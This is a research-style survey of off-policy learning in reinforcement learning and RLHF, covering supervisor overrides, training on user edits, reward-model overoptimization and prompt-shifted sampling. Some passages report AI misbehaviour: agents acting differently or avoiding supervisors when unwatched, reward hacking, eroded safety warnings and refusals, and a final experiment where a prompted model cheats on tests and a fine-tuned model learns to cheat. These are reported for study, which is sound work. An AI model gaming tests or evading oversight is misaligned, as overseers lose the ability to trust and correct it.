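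In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones with a memory of past observations. They logged the chosen and executed actions separately and masked out the advantage at overridden steps. The drones still often performed badly after a supervisor returned control, because the override had altered their memory as well as their flight path. When the researchers put the altered memory into a drone that had flown without an override, its collision rate still rose. Resetting the memory made the results worse.

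Conrad and colleagues gave the policy its own last chosen action and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced that action. In their main tests, this helped the policy recover from overrides, and the share of flights in which an override led to a collision after control returned to the policy fell from 15% to between 4% and 6%. A possible drawback, which they didn't test, is that the policy can also detect from the signal when someone is supervising it. In an environment from Leike and colleagues that illustrates the risk, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a forbidden shortcut but is present only half the time. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, so the policy with the highest reward takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent.

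### When the supervisor leaves

The drawback of indifference is that a policy that ignores overrides may keep choosing the blocked action, and will execute it once the supervisor is gone. Suppose the supervisor stops the robot in the rain because water damages its motors, but the reward doesn't include the damage. An indifferent robot learns to go outside in any weather. This does little harm as long as someone stops it in the rain, but without the supervisor it gets wet on every rainy day.

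If the reward is correct, as Orseau and Armstrong assume, an indifferent policy is also the right one to run without supervision. But people often intervene because the reward leaves something out, and an indifferent algorithm discards the information in those overrides.

Imitation can preserve that information. A robot that can see the weather could learn from the supervisor to stop when it rains, and would still stop after the supervisor had left. Results from Daneshmand and colleagues support this. Besides masking, their method trains the policy to imitate the recovery controller's actions, but only where the recovery succeeded. On a simulated four-legged robot whose recovery controller often failed, the full method averaged a reward of 3,124 with 90 falls with the controller switched off. The next-best variant averaged 1,215 with 460 falls. Tests of the separate components suggest that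 most of this gain came from the imitation. On another four-legged robot, the policy still did worse without the controller than with it.

Developers of automatic safety filters often penalize overrides. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) explains why a penalty helps when a filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions lead to the same executed action and the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which was closer to being safe. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the filter always switches to a fixed fallback and the executed action no longer depends on the policy. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction restores the missing information.

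When the supervisor is human, a penalty for overrides also gives the agent a new reason to avoid them. It can do this by choosing safer actions, as the developers want, or by going where the supervisor can't see it. The developers can rule out this evasion only if the supervisor can intervene everywhere.

Developers can check for both problems before they remove the supervisor by logging the actions the agent chooses. If the agent still often chooses blocked actions, it depends on the supervisor for safety. If it rarely does, developers also need to compare how often it enters supervised and unsupervised areas, since it may have learned to avoid the supervisor instead of the danger.

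## User edits as training data

A person who edits a chatbot's draft replaces some of its words, much as a supervisor who overrides a robot replaces its action. Writing assistants and coding tools collect these edits without paying for them, because users edit for their own purposes.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) analyses how to train on these records. Each record contains a prompt x, the model's draft y and the user's final text y′, which equals y if the user changed nothing. The draft comes from a reference policy π_ref, the deployed model. The final text comes from an unknown distribution q(y′ | x, y) that describes how users edit. The formulas below leave out x.

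### Three readings of one edit

Developers can treat the user's final text, y′, as an example to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning then maximizes the average of log π(y′). This works if users turn drafts into nearly ideal answers, but if they fix only some of the problems, the model is trained to imitate the rest.

They can also treat the edit as a preference for y′ over y. Misra and colleagues use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. It maximizes the average of

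log σ( β log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)] − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and a smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref. The final text only has to be better than the draft.

Or they can treat the amount of editing as a cost c, counted as the tokens that the user inserted, deleted or replaced. They fit a function f to predict the cost of a draft by minimizing the average of (f(y) − c)². Then they train the policy to minimize the average, over its own answers, of

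f(y) + β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

This assumes that heavier editing means a worse draft, so correcting one digit in a drug dose counts for almost nothing.

Misra and colleagues compare all three with the policy π* that best trades expected edit cost against distance from π_ref. It has the same form as OAPL's target, with π_ref as the sampler and −c(y) as the reward, where c(y) is now the expected cost of draft y. For imitation and preference, they assume that users satisfy a "balance equation":

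q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y).

If π* makes one text three times as likely as another, users must change the worse text into the better one three times as often as the reverse. Users must also turn any given draft into the best answer in a single edit with probability at least γ.

Under these assumptions, imitation leaves an error of up to roughly (1 − γ) times the distance between π_ref and π*, however many edits the developers collect. Preference learning avoids this error, but its data must cover the relevant answers, and the number of edits required grows exponentially with how far the policy may move from π_ref. Learning from cost does not rely on the balance equation, but it requires a simple cost function. The number of edits it needs grows with the average squared importance weight, (π*/π_ref)², so it needs many more when the drafts have a low effective sample size for π*.

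Since no method is always best, Misra and colleagues combine them in two ways. Early ensembling adds the imitation objective to the preference objective. Late ensembling trains several policies separately, tries each on live users, and chooses more and more often the one whose drafts users edit least.

### Results with simulated users

The experiments covered summarization and email writing, and a 32-billion-parameter model simulated the user in place of humans. It edited drafts by Llama 3.1 to fit a hidden list of style preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. A "strong" user applied the whole list, and a "weak" user applied a random part of it. Training used 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. Each test used 200 tasks and the strong user. The table gives the edit distance divided by the draft's length, averaged over three runs. Lower values are better.

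| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitation helped far more when the training user was strong, as the theory predicts. The theory does not explain why DPO did worse than no training in the same column. Models trained with DPO or early ensembling tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers trimmed the repetition, but the scores may still partly reflect this instability.

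The ensembles were the safest choice. Each was about 0.16 behind the best method in its worst setting, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO. The pattern held when a different model played the test user. Misra and colleagues never ran the cost method, which they considered too hard to implement.

### Pairs with only one text from the model

Preference learning normally assumes that both texts in a pair are independent samples from the same policy. Here the model wrote one and a user produced the other. The balance equation makes up for this. The same pair can arise because the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the other way round. Under the balance equation, the first case makes up a share σ((c(y) − c(y′))/β) of these pairs, which is the kind of preference probability DPO expects. (The paper omits the division by β, so its DPO loss aims exactly at π* only if β is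 1. The experiments used 0.1 and 0.5.)

The argument holds only if the model can write either text. In the experiments, the model always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt had only one possible draft and the reverse edit could never occur.

If the assumption fails, the edited text is still labelled the winner in every pair. Any feature more common in edited text then predicts the winner, whether or not it improves the answer. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to favour users' abbreviations or typing errors.

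Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *More is Less*, although they studied whole answers rather than edits. They trained models with DPO on 10,000 safety-related prompts, then tried to elicit harmful answers with 100 test requests. For Llama 3.1, the attacks succeeded 27% of the time after training on a dataset's original human-labelled pairs. When they kept the preferred answers but replaced the rejected ones with the model's own, the success rate rose to 64%. When the model wrote both answers and a reward model ranked them, the rate was 16%.

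When one answer in a pair came from GPT-4o and the other from the model, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell the two sources apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial differences between the sources. Matching the answers' length or relevance, or cleaning up their formatting, did not solve the problem. Another possible cause is that the team labelled these pairs by source without checking that the preferred answer was safer. An edited text shares most of its words with the draft, so the effect could be weaker for edits.

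### Edits based on information the model lacked

A user may also add a fact that was not in the prompt. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 medical notes that an AI product drafted and clinicians edited. It estimates that over 45% of the notes contain at least one edit that the model's inputs do not support, such as a test result missing from those inputs. The estimate is rough because it relies on an automatic tagger, which flagged 57% of the notes, and one researcher's check of a sample of 20, which confirmed 80%.

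An edit like this can be correct and still be a bad training example, because the model can only learn to invent such facts. To test this, Jeong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to edit draft hospital summaries to be closer to versions written by clinicians. They then trained three small models to imitate the edited drafts. The trained models' summaries matched the clinicians' content better but were less accurate relative to the inputs. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for one model and from 2.92 to 1.95 for another.

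Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. They judged the untrained model's summary better grounded than that of the model trained on raw edits in eight cases, but better grounded than that of the model trained on filtered edits in only one. The filter was imperfect, since the tagger's labels matched clinicians' judgments on about 78% of the edits checked for one of the models.

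### Faults that users leave in place

Users correct only the errors they notice and take the trouble to fix. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some with planted errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

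An unedited answer is therefore weak evidence of quality. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error, and users leave 40% of the flawed drafts and 70% of the sound ones unedited. Then 12.5% of the unedited drafts are still flawed. Imitation copies their errors, and treating edits as a cost gives these drafts a perfect score. DPO learns nothing from unedited drafts, because the two terms in its loss cancel when y′ = y.

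The weak user in Misra and colleagues' work skips preferences at random, so every fault gets corrected somewhere in the data. Real users may consistently miss the same subtle errors, which more data would not fix.

Drafts that users discard don't produce edit records. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. If they discarded the worst drafts, the edits would contain little evidence of the model's most serious failures.

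### No sampling probability for the edited text

As with LUFFY's outside solutions, developers do not know how likely the edited text was under the process that produced it. That probability is the sum of π_ref(y) q(y′ | y) over all possible drafts y, and q is unknown. Developers can compute π_ref(y′), the probability that the model would have written the text unaided, but using it in an importance weight would correct for the wrong sampler.

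DPO can run without q because it needs only π and π_ref, but it does not correct for which edits users make. The cost reading avoids the problem because it scores the draft, and the developers can record the draft's probability. This works only if the model samples its drafts. If it always picks the most probable token, the support condition fails for every other answer.

### Having the model rewrite marked spans

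In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlight passages they like or dislike in a model's answer and give reasons. The same model, rather than the annotators, then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each version becomes the preferred text in a pair with the version before it. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers.

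They trained Llama 3.1 on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the resulting models' answers. The model trained on ordinary comparisons between two sampled answers had an Elo rating of 1465 (higher means more wins), compared with 1612 for pairs of the original and the fully revised answer and 1634 for the step-by-step chain. Marking passages took annotators only 9% longer than choosing between two answers. The ratings rest on 263 human comparisons over 40 prompts, enough to narrowly favour the chain over ordinary comparisons but not over pairs with the fully revised answer.

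The method reduces several of the biases above. Both texts in a pair come from the same model, so a reward model cannot identify the preferred one by recognising human writing. In most pairs both versions have already been through some rewriting, which makes it harder to tell the preferred version from the rejected one by signs of rewriting alone. A pattern that grows with each revision, such as added length, would still distinguish them. The rewriter works from the source document, which should limit unsupported facts, although an annotator's comments could still introduce some.

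Selection bias remains. Annotators who must read closely probably miss less than busy users do, but different annotators rarely marked the same passages. The probability of a revised answer is also still unavailable, and CH-Wang and colleagues note that this rules out GRPO and similar methods. Some steps may not improve the answer, since a half-revised text can be inconsistent. DPO sometimes broke down completely on the step-by-step pairs, so CH-Wang and colleagues used a different loss designed for pairs of similar texts.

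### A warning that some users delete

Suppose a model adds a 20-word safety warning to 90% of its answers to some kind of question, and the rest of the answer is 180 words long. Of the users who see the warning, 20% delete it. Of those who don't, 1% add one. If training fits the data exactly, one round has these effects:

| Reading of the edits | Answers with the warning |
|---|---|
| Before training | 90% |
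| Imitation | 72% |
| Preference, β = 1 | 5% |
| Preference, β = 0.5 | 0.03% |
| Cost, β = 0.1 | 88% |

Imitation copies the users' deletion rate. If developers repeat the cycle with each new model, the warning appears in only 13% of answers after ten rounds, even though 80% of the users who saw it in each round kept it. DPO removes the warning much faster because it ignores the users who kept it and learns only from changed texts, where deletions outnumber additions by 180 to 1. The cost reading hardly changes how often the warning appears, because deleting 20 words out of 200 is a small edit. At β = 1, it would leave the warning in about 90% of answers, compared with 5% for the preference reading. The two readings would lead to the same policy if these users satisfied the balance equation at β = 1, so the users do not satisfy it.

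If a user replaces a 20-word refusal with 200 words of their own, the edit cost relative to the draft's length is 10, a hundred times that of deleting the warning. If 5% of users do this and compliant answers need no editing, treating edits as a cost with β = 0.1 divides the odds of refusing by about 150. Users who give up after a refusal leave no edit.

Some deletions are harmless, such as when a doctor removes a warning they have already given the patient in person, but the final text does not show why the doctor removed it. The filter of Jeong and colleagues would probably keep such an edit, because the shorter text is still consistent with the inputs. Neither Jeong and colleagues, Misra and colleagues, nor CH-Wang and colleagues measured what happens to warnings or refusals.

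To see the effect, developers would need to log every warning shown, including those users kept, and ask users for a reason when they delete one. The form that CH-Wang and colleagues gave annotators already lists "flags an important caveat" as a reason to like a passage. Experts would have to judge separately whether each warning was needed, because general preferences are a poor substitute for that judgment. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did in 5,168 comparisons of clinical answers.

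Developers could then train one model on the edits as they are and another on a copy with the deleted warnings restored, and count how often each model warns on prompts where the experts agree that a warning is needed.

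## Reward models trained on an earlier policy's answers

Users edit drafts written by the model deployed at the time, and paid annotators compare answers from the model that exists when labelling starts. A reward model trained on these edits and comparisons then scores answers from a policy that reinforcement learning keeps changing. The reward model's training data are therefore off-policy even if every rollout used in the policy gradient comes from the current policy.

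### Fitting scores to comparisons

An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer a has a score R(a), and that the annotator prefers a to b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ is the same function as in DPO. Training chooses the reward model's parameters θ to minimize the average, over all labelled pairs, of

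−log σ( R(winner) − R(loser) ).

If the winner's score is 2 points higher than the loser's, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss.

The policy then learns to maximize R, usually minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the starting model. After a while, the quality of the answers often stalls or falls while the reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The reward kept increasing, but the policy's score on a separate counselling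 benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. When they trained on short stories with another reward model, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic".

### Why more old data does not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute overoptimization to the change of policy. Let π₁ be the policy that wrote the labelled answers and πᵢ a later one. With unlimited data from π₁, training the reward model finds the parameters with the lowest expected loss on π₁'s answers. If the model cannot match human judgement everywhere, those parameters generally don't give the lowest loss on πᵢ's answers.

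Suppose people like summaries of about 50 words best, and the reward model scores a summary of x words as θx. The model can favour longer summaries or shorter ones, but no length in between. Annotators compare summaries that differ by ten words, and we leave out pairs with one summary on each side of 50 words. In 90% of the old policy's remaining pairs, both summaries are under 50 words and the longer one wins. In the other 10%, both are over 50 words and the shorter one wins. The loss is lowest when the model gives the longer summary a 90% chance of winning, so 10θ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. More pairs from the old policy would give the same θ.

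The policy learns to write longer summaries until the proportions reverse and 90% of pairs are over 50 words. On this new mix, the best fit is 10θ = −2.2, and the old reward model picks the wrong summary 90% of the time.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated the data, even with infinite data. The paper favours a model that reads both answers together and predicts which one people prefer. In the ideal case, such a model does not depend on which policy generated the answers, but with limited data it still can.

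The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent a peak at 50 words. A model that could represent one would fit both kinds of pair, and would become accurate on long summaries as the old policy produced more of them. Real reward models are large neural networks, so their errors on new answers may come as much from a shortage of relevant examples as from an inability to fit them.

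### Reweighting the old judgements

The proposed remedy, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), keeps the old pairs and multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [πᵢ(winner) × πᵢ(loser)] / [π₁(winner) × π₁(loser)].

The weight is the product of two probability ratios, one for each answer, because the old policy sampled both. The annotator's probability of choosing the winner cancels, as long as people would judge the same pair the same way today. In the summary example, each long summary is three times as likely under the new policy and each short one a third as likely. Long pairs get a weight of 9 and short pairs 1/9, which changes their shares from 10% and 90% to 90% and 10%. The weighted fit is −2.2, which is the correct value.

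Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so OCRM works in rounds:

1. The developers sample pairs of answers from the starting model and have them labelled once.
2. They train a reward model on these pairs, weighted for the current policy. In the first round every weight is 1.
3. They train the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples, penalizing its divergence from the policy at the start of the round.
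4. They reset PPO's value network and optimizer, compute new weights for the old pairs, and return to step 2.

### What 400 tokens do to a weight

If the new policy's log-probability is on average 0.01 per token higher than the earlier policy's across a pair of 200-token answers, the log of the pair's importance weight is 400 × 0.01 = 4, and the weight is e⁴, or about 55. If one pair in a set of 1,000 has this weight and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 276.

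Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that shows the same cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted reward model's loss on the new policy's answers exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

4W × complexity + W × C × √(2 ln(2/δ)/N).

Here W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and N is the number of pairs. The complexity term measures how easily reward models of this kind fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows. Their main experiments used 278,496 pairs. With C = 1 and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.005 if W is 1 and 0.28 if W is 55. For comparison, a reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69. Reducing the second term to 0.005 when W is 55 would take 55², or about 3,000, times as many labelled pairs.

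Raising the weights to a power η between 0 and 1 flattens them, which reduces the variance. The correction is complete at η = 1 and absent at η = 0. In between, the reward model is biased towards the old policy's answers. In the summary example, the flattened fit is 10θ = (1 − 2η) × 2.2, so the reward model still favours longer summaries when η is below 0.5.

The language experiments flattened the importance weights with an exponent of η = 0.001, which turns a weight of 55 into 1.004. For one pair to count twice as much as another, their original weights would have to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The weights were also capped at 10 before flattening, with no noticeable effect. The loss used to retrain the reward models was therefore probably close to the uncorrected one, which makes it hard to credit the results to importance weighting.

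### Summaries and chatbot answers

In a two-dimensional toy problem that tested the full weights, the reward model was a tiny network that could not represent the true reward everywhere. Ordinary PPO improved at first and then got worse, while OCRM came close to the best policy in three rounds.

In the language experiments, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human annotators. It both labelled the training pairs and judged whether a trained model's answers beat the dataset's reference answers. The table gives the win rates for summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot answers. WPO is a version of DPO that weights each pair by the current policy's probability of both answers, without dividing by the old policy's probability of them. RLP-SPG retrains the reward model on the policy's new answers, using automatically generated labels.

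| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Chatbot, Pythia 1B | Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 31.6% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| RLP-SPG | 57.1% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| PPO | 62.9% | 80.5% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 71.4% | 87.7% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 73.6% | 89.6% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

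The gains on summaries are large. They also appeared on a 6.9-billion-parameter model (79.8%, compared with 64.9% for GRPO) and when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the verdicts (70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO). The chatbot gains are only about three points. The first column averages three runs, but the others show one run each. Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO.

In separate runs on summaries, PPO reached a win rate of 59.6% and three rounds of OCRM reached 71.7%. PPO with the original reward model, but with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy, reached 67.5%. This suggests that moving the reference point accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The other four percentage points could come from the weights, from training a fresh reward model, or from chance, since each figure is a single run. A run that retrained the reward model with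 equal weights would help separate these explanations, but Ackermann and colleagues did not report one. When they varied η from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate moved between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend.

OCRM is therefore a good training recipe whose theory remains largely untested on language models.

### New labels, or new answers without labels

The most direct alternative is to label new answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes doing this in rounds. In each round, developers sample pairs of answers from the current policy, have them labelled, and train the next reward model on the newest pairs, on all pairs so far, or on a sample of them. In the summary example, 1,000 old pairs have an effective sample size of 123 after reweighting for the new policy, so they are worth about as much as 123 new labels. New labels are therefore attractive when the policy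 has changed a lot, even if each one is expensive.

Updating a reward model on new data can also make it worse. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) updated a reward model continuously during reinforcement learning on a 1-billion-parameter model. With naive updates, the reward model's accuracy soon collapsed towards chance, and the policy did worse than with a fixed reward model. In tests on another small model, a strategy for balancing the updates raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.4 to 16.7.

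A third option uses new answers but no new labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, introduced DIAL, which trains one language model with two outputs. The first is a Bradley–Terry score fitted to the labelled pairs. The second is a critic that learns to distinguish labelled from unlabelled answers by the model's internal representations of them. The language model is trained against the critic to make the two sets of representations hard to tell apart. Wu and Choudhury measure the gap between the sets by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. They bound the reward model's error on the unlabelled set by its error on the labelled set plus K/2 times this distance, where K limits how steeply the score can change.

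They tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter model on four kinds of shift:

| Labelled data → new data | Without DIAL | With DIAL | Trained on labels for the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Clean → noisy text (accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 10 safety examples → full dataset (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments → long essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

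DIAL worked almost as well as having the missing labels when only the language changed, but on essays it closed about a seventh of the gap, and two simpler methods did equally well. Of the four tests, the one on essays seems closest to the case where a policy starts writing a different kind of answer, but none of the tests involved a policy that changed during reinforcement learning.

Matching representations also doesn't guarantee that preferences carry over. In the summary example, a model could represent each summary by its length relative to the average of its own set. The critic then couldn't distinguish the old short summaries from the new long ones, but the reward model would still score longer summaries higher and would be wrong about most of the new ones.

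### Retraining on discovered exploits

Baldo and colleagues tried to improve the reward model by finding out how the policy exploits it, which is the remedy many developers would try first. In their system, Dynalize, a large language model reads a sample of the policy's answers every five training steps and describes suspicious habits that the reward model seems to favour. A second model checks every answer for these habits, and each one it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. This worked well while the policy was training. Late in training, the policy scored 3.84 on the counselling benchmark, compared with 3.39 when trained with the reward model alone.

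They then used the list of habits to build about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer had none of these habits and a high score from the original reward model, and the rejected answer had at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy was trained against this new model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the habits that Dynalize found this time were new.

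The new pairs also came from earlier policies, ones that had learned to exploit the old reward model. They gave the reward model examples of what was wrong with those policies' answers, but little evidence about what answers the next policy would give. The team's method of choosing the preferred answers may have made this worse, because those answers could contain any flaw that the original reward model scored highly and Dynalize had not listed. The team retrained the reward model only once, on one task, so repeated retraining might still eventually leave no exploits to find.

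A reward can remain reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge model whose probabilities of correctness had been calibrated beforehand, and compared them with an answer key, which the judge never saw, on 25,600 of the policy's own samples per run. The judge's average error in stated probability was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a different kind of judge built on the same underlying model, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, these tasks had right or wrong answers, unlike counselling replies, which have no answer key.

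### Which model wrote the answer

Developers often collect answers from many models, because a varied pool covers more of what a future policy might write. But which model wrote an answer can then predict whether it wins. Suppose each pair has one answer from model X and one from model Y, and X's answers win 80% of the time because they are more accurate. A reward model that only detects X's style gets 80% of the pairs right, and its loss is lowest when it gives that style a bonus of ln 4, or about 1.4 points. A policy can then gain that bonus by imitating X's phrasing, without becoming more accurate. If X wrote both answers, both would get the bonus, and the reward model would have to use some other difference to predict the winner.

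*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind this worry, which is that the link between real quality and human preference should stay the same when a different model writes the answers, while the link between style and preference may not. Their method adds pairs of answers that differ in one aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy. It also matches pairs of answers with unrelated questions and labels them as ties, which teaches the reward model not to reward style alone. Accuracy on the safety part of a standard benchmark rose by up to 13 points, but this did not test whether the reward model could still identify which model wrote an answer.

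Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of such recognition in *One Bias After Another*. For 4,800 answers by 24 language models, they measured how much more typical each answer was of one reference model than of nine others. This measure correlated with the scores from all five reward models they tested. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some reference models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in rank. Some of this may be legitimate, since a model whose style scores well may also write better answers. Fein and colleagues reduced biases about length and hedging by deleting a direction from the reward model's internal activations, but they consider sensitivity to model style too entangled with content for this fix.

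Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reinforcement learning can give much worse results when the reward model and the policy were trained from different base models, even if the reward model scores well on benchmarks.

Pooling answers from several models can also make the trained model less safe. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train six models on pairs of answers. In some runs, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool written by six or eleven models. For Llama 3.1, harmful requests succeeded 26% of the time with the smaller pool, 30% with the larger one, and 16% when the model wrote every answer itself. Self-written pairs gave the lowest rate for all six trained models, while scores on general tasks hardly differed. The test had only 100 requests, so the gap for any one model could be partly chance, but the consistency across six is fairly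 convincing. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so these results are only indirect evidence of how pooling would affect one.

Importance weights could in principle reduce the shortcut, because they count pairs more heavily when both answers resemble the current policy's. But computing them requires the probability that each source model assigned to its answer, and public collections of answers rarely include it. Ackermann and colleagues name this as a limitation of OCRM.

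### A harmful answer that nobody labelled

The support condition always holds because a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, as Ackermann and colleagues note, but this is of little practical use. If the old policy gives a harmful answer a probability of 10⁻¹², the chance that it appears among 557,000 labelled answers is less than one in a million. Weighting only changes the loss on pairs in the data, so it cannot help with an answer that is missing. As with the rare harmful act in off-policy evaluation, the effective sample size does not show the problem. The reward model has to extrapolate a score from whatever labelled answers the harmful one resembles, and the score may well be high if the answer is fluent and confident.

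*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes this with a coverage coefficient, which grows with the average squared weight. The coefficient measures how much the reward model's error can be amplified when a policy moves towards answers that the earlier policy rarely gave. If the probability of the harmful answer rises from 10⁻¹² to 1%, that answer alone adds 0.01²/10⁻¹², or 100 million, to the average squared weight. A guarantee multiplied by a number of that order is too loose to be useful.

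The KL penalty gives some protection, although *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that it cannot fully prevent reward hacking. Suppose the reward model scores the harmful answer 1 point above every other answer, and the penalty has a strength of 0.05, the default in most of the OCRM experiments. The best policy then makes the harmful answer e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as it is under the reference model. That raises its probability to about 0.05%, and with a fixed reference model it stays there however long training lasts. OCRM updates the reference model each round, so in the second round the same calculation makes the harmful answer almost certain, and the retrained reward model has no new evidence against it. This is a worst case, because a real policy would have to sample the answer before training could reinforce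 it. Still, updating the reference model produced most of OCRM's measured gain and also removes this limit on the harmful answer's probability, and Ackermann and colleagues did not test for harmful answers.

Collecting new labels between rounds could reveal the problem. If the probability of a harmful answer were 0.05%, 10,000 new answers would contain about five harmful ones, and annotators could mark them as worse than the alternatives. DIAL would receive the same five answers without labels and train the model to represent them like the harmless ones.

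Developers can also write harmful answers, or get them from another model, and label them before training starts. These examples cover only the harms the developers think of. They also bring back the problem of authorship. If another model wrote all the harmful examples, the reward model can learn to penalize that model's style instead of the harm. Including harmless answers by the same model would make style a much less useful shortcut.

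## Answers sampled under one prompt and trained under another

A new prompt is enough to give a language model a second behaviour policy, even if its parameters stay the same. Given a prompt x, the model produces an answer y with probability π(y | x). Adding an instruction or a hint turns x into g(x), and the probability becomes π(y | g(x)). If developers sample answers under g(x) but compute gradients as though the prompt had been x, the training is off-policy even when the staleness is zero.

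The same model can have very different policies under the sampling and training prompts. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested a model on hard mathematics problems. Its success rate was 9% with the problem alone and 79% when the prompt also contained a full reference solution.

Suppose a model asks permission before a risky step 50% of the time, or 90% of the time when its prompt tells it to ask. Every answer gets a reward of 1. If developers sample with the instruction and train without it, using no baseline and no importance weight, the gradient on the logit for asking is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.4, so the model learns to ask more often even without the instruction. If they instead sampled with an instruction to hurry that cut the rate to 10%, the gradient would be −0.4, and the model would learn to ask less often. Sampling from a quantized copy causes the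 same drift towards the sampler, but here the developers choose the direction of the drift.

### Clean answers that taught a model to cheat

The direction can also be wrong by accident. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment by Azarbal in which a model learned to cheat from answers that did not cheat:

1. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, solved coding problems whose prompts showed several test cases, one of them wrong. To pass the wrong test, the code had to recognize that particular input and return the wrong output.
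2. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) told the model to pass the tests even if that meant cheating in this way. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
3. Azarbal sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats with a judge model and by hand. This left 146 answers.
4. She fine-tuned the model on these answers with the system prompt removed.

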